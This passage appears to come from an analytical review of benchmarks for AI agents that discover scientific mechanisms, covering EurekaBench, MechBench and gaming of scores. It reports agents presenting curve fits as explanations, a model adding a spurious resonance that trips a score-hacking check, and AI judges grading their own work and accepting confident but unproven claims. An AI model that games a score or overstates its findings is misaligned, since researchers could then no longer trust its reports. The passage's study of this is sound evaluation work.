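The two-position limit also suits this test because every star in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass. If the masses varied, the network would need at least three positions, since two would show how fast the planet was moving but not how strongly the star pulled. Someone also has to know that the law involves acceleration to choose the right limit. Choosing the limit this way assumes much less than building two of Newton's laws into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did, but it is still a structural prior.

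Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that their method finds only quantities a researcher already knows to look for, and that the network never outputs an equation.

### Agents on partly solved research problems

A network like this receives fixed data, but an AI agent can choose its own experiments, which should help it find the mechanism. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, in six fields including neuroscience, astrophysics and fusion. In one problem, two models of a planned fusion reactor agree on how well it holds its heat but differ by a factor of two in the power they predict, and the agent has to find out why.

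For each problem the agent gets a simulator or similar tool, a powerful graphics processor, up to 1,000 steps and four hours. It can search the web, but not for the studies behind the problem. It submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions and a log of its experiments. The submission then goes through three tests:

- *Constraints.* AI judges check whether the mechanism contradicts any basic assumption of the field.
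- *Prediction.* The program makes predictions for held-out data.
- *Insight.* The judges answer yes-or-no questions about what the mechanism explains, 306 in all. For the flow of Antarctic ice, for example, they cover why ice deforms differently when it is squeezed and when it is stretched.

The judges can run further experiments to see what follows from a mechanism, but they may not change the mechanism. A combined score is the sum of the points for prediction and insight, or zero if the mechanism fails any constraint.

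| Source of the mechanism | Prediction | Insight | Problems with a failed constraint, out of 26 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' existing solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 | 18.4% |
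| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 | 14.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 | 12.9% |

The two best agents came close to the human solutions on prediction but were far behind on insight. On average, no agent surpassed the scientists, although the abstract describes agents as doing so. The two best agents had the same prediction score, but their insight scores differed by 13 points. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the one with better predictions had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time. That figure would be about 50% if the two scores were unrelated, so prediction accuracy is only a weak indicator of insight.

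The gap between agents and people is probably smaller than it appears in the table. No scientist took this test under a four-hour limit. The human scores are for existing solutions to each problem, and the insight questions come partly from the same body of research. An agent would get no credit for an important discovery that the experts had not thought to ask about. The constraint failures are harder to excuse because they involve assumptions that specialists take for granted. However, a problem counts as failed if either of the two judges objects.

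The judges are a weak point. Both, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also among the agents under test, so each judges its own work. Geng and colleagues warn that the judges may accept a confident conclusion without checking that it follows from the mechanism, and their experts found some verdicts too generous. The fusion expert preferred Claude Fable 5.1's submission to the others but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

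The insight score also includes conclusions that the agents did not reach, because it measures what a judge can derive from a mechanism with the help of the simulator. When the judges counted only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

### What the experts found in the logs

The scores do not show how the agents went wrong, so specialists in neuroscience and fusion read the experiment logs of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one neuroscience problem, about how the roundworm *C. elegans* zigzags towards food, an agent adjusted the strength of the connections between nerve cells until the simulated response matched the target, then presented the fitted result as the mechanism. This is curve fitting, and many other circuits might have matched the target after similar adjustment.

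In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that part of its result came from the simulation's minimum rate for the spread of heat and particles, but it never lowered that minimum to check. GPT-6 Astra recorded how the plasma responded to differences in temperature and density, then stopped without investigating whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance.

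The agents also made good decisions, such as rejecting explanations that the evidence contradicted. In a problem about how the worm navigates, GPT-6 Astra reported that "No navigation mechanism has been established". It explained that the task asked about signals for turning and steering, but the simulator returned only cell voltages and calcium levels, and it had been given no definition relating the two. If so, the failure was partly due to how the problem was set. Claude Fable 5.1 gave a full account of how the worm ends a turn, though it recorded in its log that it had not examined true left-right steering.

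GPT-6 Astra's caution earns no credit on EurekaBench, because a submission that claims no mechanism supports no insights. A researcher who prefers "I don't know" to a doubtful explanation would rank some submissions differently.

### Planted mechanisms

Nobody has a complete answer to the EurekaBench problems. MechBench, a set of tests from the Tsinghua group behind SRHarness, uses simulated systems whose mechanism the builders know. 机器之心 describes how they made it:

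1. They took 16 types of mechanism from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.
2. They altered each one in scientifically meaningful ways, so that a model could not simply recite the textbook version.
3. They removed the internal variables and generated data containing only what an observer could measure.
4. They looked for other plausible mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and dropped the problem if they found one.

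The fourth step, which deals with identifiability, would remove the two reactions that split molecule A into different pieces but obey the same equations. An agent's failure on the remaining problems would then not be due to the data, unless the builders missed a rival mechanism.

The agent sees the observations and some scientific background, and must return both the law that connects the measurements and the mechanism behind it. A probe then checks whether the mechanism gives the right value for a hidden quantity that the law alone does not determine. This tests the mechanism only if the quantity cannot be calculated without it. The article's example is a planet's acceleration, which is supposed to separate Newton's mechanism from Kepler's law. The example is not ideal, because for a circular orbit anyone can calculate the acceleration from the radius and the period without knowing about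 gravity.

The group analysed a core set of 80 problems in detail. Both models ran in Codex, and the percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

| Model | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Correct law, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 (35.0%) | 11 (13.75%) | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 (72.5%) | 38 (47.5%) | 25 |

With GPT-6 Astra, the agent found the right law but the wrong mechanism in 25 problems. In five others, it found the right mechanism but the wrong law, perhaps because it made a mistake in deriving the law from the mechanism. On the hardest problems, which had five alterations, it recovered half of the laws but only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

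When the group also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law at the start, it recovered the mechanism in 36 core-set problems, up from 11. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in finding the law, but it still could not recover the mechanism in the other 44 problems.

GPT-6 Astra recovered mechanisms on MechBench more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its insight score on EurekaBench was only slightly higher, at 29.4% compared with 25.9%. One likely reason is that MechBench is designed to give the agent sufficient data and its mechanisms resemble known ones, whereas on EurekaBench the agent must decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so both sets of scores may understate what current agents can do.

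*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) introduces another set of tests, MechHypoBench. The paper notes that real data are complex but rarely identify a single, fully specified mechanism, so MechHypoBench pairs realistic empirical data with a mechanism that its builders control. Agents could inspect the data and run analyses repeatedly before proposing a mechanism, but their proposals still left substantial room for improvement.

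### Missing a mechanism and gaming a score

Geng and colleagues write that agents "intentionally treat scientific mechanism discovery as an optimization task". The paper's scores and logs show that agents often optimised predictions, but not that they meant to pass off a good fit as an explanation. This difference affects the remedy, because an agent that cannot find a mechanism needs better data or more ability, while one that games its score needs a score it cannot manipulate.

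Gaming is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which the searcher raises its score in a way it has reason to know defeats the purpose. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which tested 14 models, reports a case that comes close. One problem was to find a formula for how readily gold absorbs neutrons of different energies. Absorption peaks sharply at certain energies, called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 equals the best published formula. But its formula included a second resonance, near 47 electronvolts, that is not in the data. The formula met only two of five scientific criteria and failed a check designed to catch score hacking, so its score for scientific validity was zero.

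Despite that check's name, this could be ordinary overfitting, with no intent to deceive. Establishing gaming would require evidence that the model knew the resonance was spurious, for instance from its notes, or that it added such terms only when it expected fit to decide the result.

Another problem in the same tests concerned the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none recovered the full law hidden in the data. This failure, which was not gaming, resembles that of the agent in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, which returned the familiar linear law of drag although its own estimate pointed to a different law.

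These explanations for a wrong answer can be told apart by experiment:

| Possible explanation | Result that would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data fit several mechanisms equally well | The agent succeeds after a change in what it can measure | The comparison planned into *LLM-IDEA* |
| The agent failed to find a mechanism that the data determine | A more capable model succeeds on the same data | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol on MechBench |
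| The agent concentrated on prediction | A reminder of the wider goal improves its explanation | Two problems in EurekaBench |
| The agent gamed the score | Its notes or actions show that it knew the improvement was false | No such evidence in the gold case |

*LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes the experiment in the first row, which keeps one law fixed and changes a single feature of how the agent observes the system. The data provably cannot determine the answer under the first setting but can under the second. The designers state in advance which quantities will be confused under the first. If an agent fails only under that setting, the failure is due to the data. According to *LLM-IDEA*, when well-known systems such as Google's AI co-scientist and Sakana's AI Scientist stop improving, they do not check whether their ideas are weak or the answer is not in the data.

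An agent that skips this check can give a convincing explanation that the evidence does not distinguish from its rivals. The 2026 conference paper *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues that this danger is especially great with language models. When data have many variables that measure what matters only indirectly, many incompatible mechanisms usually predict the same observations. A language model tends to reduce these alternatives to one explanation, and a reader may mistake its coherence for evidence. An agent could reduce the danger by listing the rival mechanisms it has not excluded and an experiment that would distinguish between them.

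### Changing what the agent aims for

If agents neglect explanation because they concentrate on prediction, a different objective should help. EurekaBench's instructions already said that another researcher would assess the insights. But while an agent works, it can measure prediction error whenever it has suitable data, and it gets no comparable feedback on insight.

Geng and colleagues tried two kinds of extra guidance with Claude Fable 5.1, on one problem about the worm's nervous system and one about the fusion reactor. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the insight part of the combined score:

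| Extra guidance | Worm's nervous system | Fusion reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder that a good mechanism also extends to new cases and opens up research | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| The insight questions themselves | 32.5 | 15.8 |

The reminder gave the agent no scientific information, so the improvement suggests that the agent was already capable of better explanations than it first gave. Testing one model on two problems is not enough to say how general this is. The larger gains from the second kind of guidance are less useful, because a scientist facing a puzzling observation has no list of what the right mechanism will explain. Once the agent has been given the questions, a high score no longer shows that it would have thought to ask them, only that it can answer them.

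Combining several objectives into one score requires deciding how to weigh them. EurekaBench's combined score makes the constraints absolute, so no amount of accuracy can compensate for a mechanism that breaks a basic assumption. This helps GPT-6 Astra, which nearly ties with Claude Fable 5.1 on the combined score because it failed the constraints on fewer problems. Prediction and insight can compensate for each other, and their weights depend on how many criteria the experts wrote. Judging from the averages for the human solutions, insight carries about 70% of the weight. A different set of questions would change that figure and could change the order of agents whose scores are this close.

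Geng and colleagues also propose training agents with rewards for testing their mechanisms and supporting their insights with experiments. If AI judges award those rewards and sometimes accept confident claims without proof, agents would learn to make such claims. Hidden quantities like those in MechBench would be a safer training signal, because a program can compare the agent's number with the true one and persuasive writing has no effect. But they are available only where someone has planted the mechanism, so human experts would still need to check the agent's explanations of real data.
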